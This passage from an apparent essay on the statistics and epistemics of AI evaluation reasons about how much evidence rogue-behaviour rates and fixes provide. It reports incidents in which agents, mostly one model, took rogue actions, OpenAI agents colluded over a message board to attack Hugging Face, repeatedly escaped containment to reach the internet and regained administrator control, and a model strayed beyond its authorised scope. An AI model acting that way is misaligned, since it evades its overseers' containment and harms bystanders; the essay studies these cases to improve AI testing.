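|0.082 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/122)

which gives roughly 4.5% to 14.4%.

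The same evidence can refute the claim that a model never behaves badly and still favor a low rate of bad behavior over a higher one. A single bad run in 122 would have done both, since it is about 10,000 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 10%. The ten bad runs observed also refute "never", but they are about 230,000 times as likely at the higher rate.

However, 8.2% is probably not the rate for any particular model or task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the runs involved seven models and that 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. Suppose Mythos 5 had 18 of the runs and accounted for 9 of the 10 bad ones. Its rate would then be 50% and the other models' combined rate about 1%, both far from 8.2%. The runs may also have covered more than one task, since UK AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, refers to two challenges, although its blog post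 mentions one. The interval accounts for chance in sampling runs from a single population, but not for a mixture of models and tasks that evaluators chose. The 8.2% figure also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because customers cannot buy the models in these configurations.

Anthropic's figure of 6 in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, roughly 1,900 times lower than UK AISI's. Both sets of runs included Mythos 5. The investigators counted different things, and the models may have had little reason to go online in most of Anthropic's runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models either organisation tested.

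Rates can also differ widely within a single set of experiments, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 joined the attack, which is at most 3.5% if there were at least 20,000 agents. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of those joined. The 700 attackers also weren't independent trials, because they persuaded and instructed one another. Someone who had calculated an upper bound from thousands of earlier clean runs would have assumed that agents behave independently, which was no longer true once they could talk to one another.

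### What survives a fix

After each incident the developers changed something, so the old record described a system that no longer existed. OpenAI's rebuilt service went online on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Those failures were weak evidence that the repair had worked, because three independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time even if each had a 63% chance of success. Agents also change their approach after a failure, and they reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the service came back.

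The repair had closed the known routes and wiped the agents' messages, but it had not changed the research model. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents were already using the service to communicate, and on 8 July its agents found a new way to do so. The old record was still accurate about the model's behaviour, but its information about particular routes out was out of date.

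The reverse also happened on 19 July, when the model had changed but the weakness in the environment remained. Agents running on a different internal model, with different later training, regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left behind.

A record of how a model behaved in an environment therefore keeps only part of its value as evidence when one of the two changes. If the containment is new, the record is still evidence of what the model will attempt, but not of whether it will succeed. If the model has been retrained, the record is still evidence of weaknesses that remain in the environment, but not of how often the new model will look for them. This assumes that the model and the environment can be judged separately, but a model may attempt things in one environment that it would never attempt in another. If both change, using the record requires a law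 that links the new system to the old one, like the law about substances that Carnap needed for his burnt match.

After the breach, OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives, locked away the weights and removed the shared service. METR could not question the model, so its investigators worked from transcripts and from the messages and files that the agents had posted. Nobody will probably run that exact system again, but the breach still shows that this kind of training can produce agents that will attack a bystander to improve a score. A clean record for this model, by contrast, would have given little reason to expect good behaviour from the next one.

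Tests can also refute a claim about a model before its public release. Suppose a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope in a company's internal tests, and the company calls off the release. The tests have refuted the strict claim that the model would stay within that scope.

Duhem's question of where the fault lies remains open in such a case. It may lie in the model, in unclear instructions or in tests that made straying look acceptable. The company can withhold the model without knowing which, because it cannot rely on the claim in any of these cases. To release the model later, it would have to decide where the fault lay. If it blamed the tests, it would need a reason other than the bad result, or no test could ever count against a model. If it retrained the model, it would need new tests as well as the old ones, because training aimed at the known failures could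 remove them and leave the wider tendency in place. The old tests alone would then no longer be a severe test of the claim.
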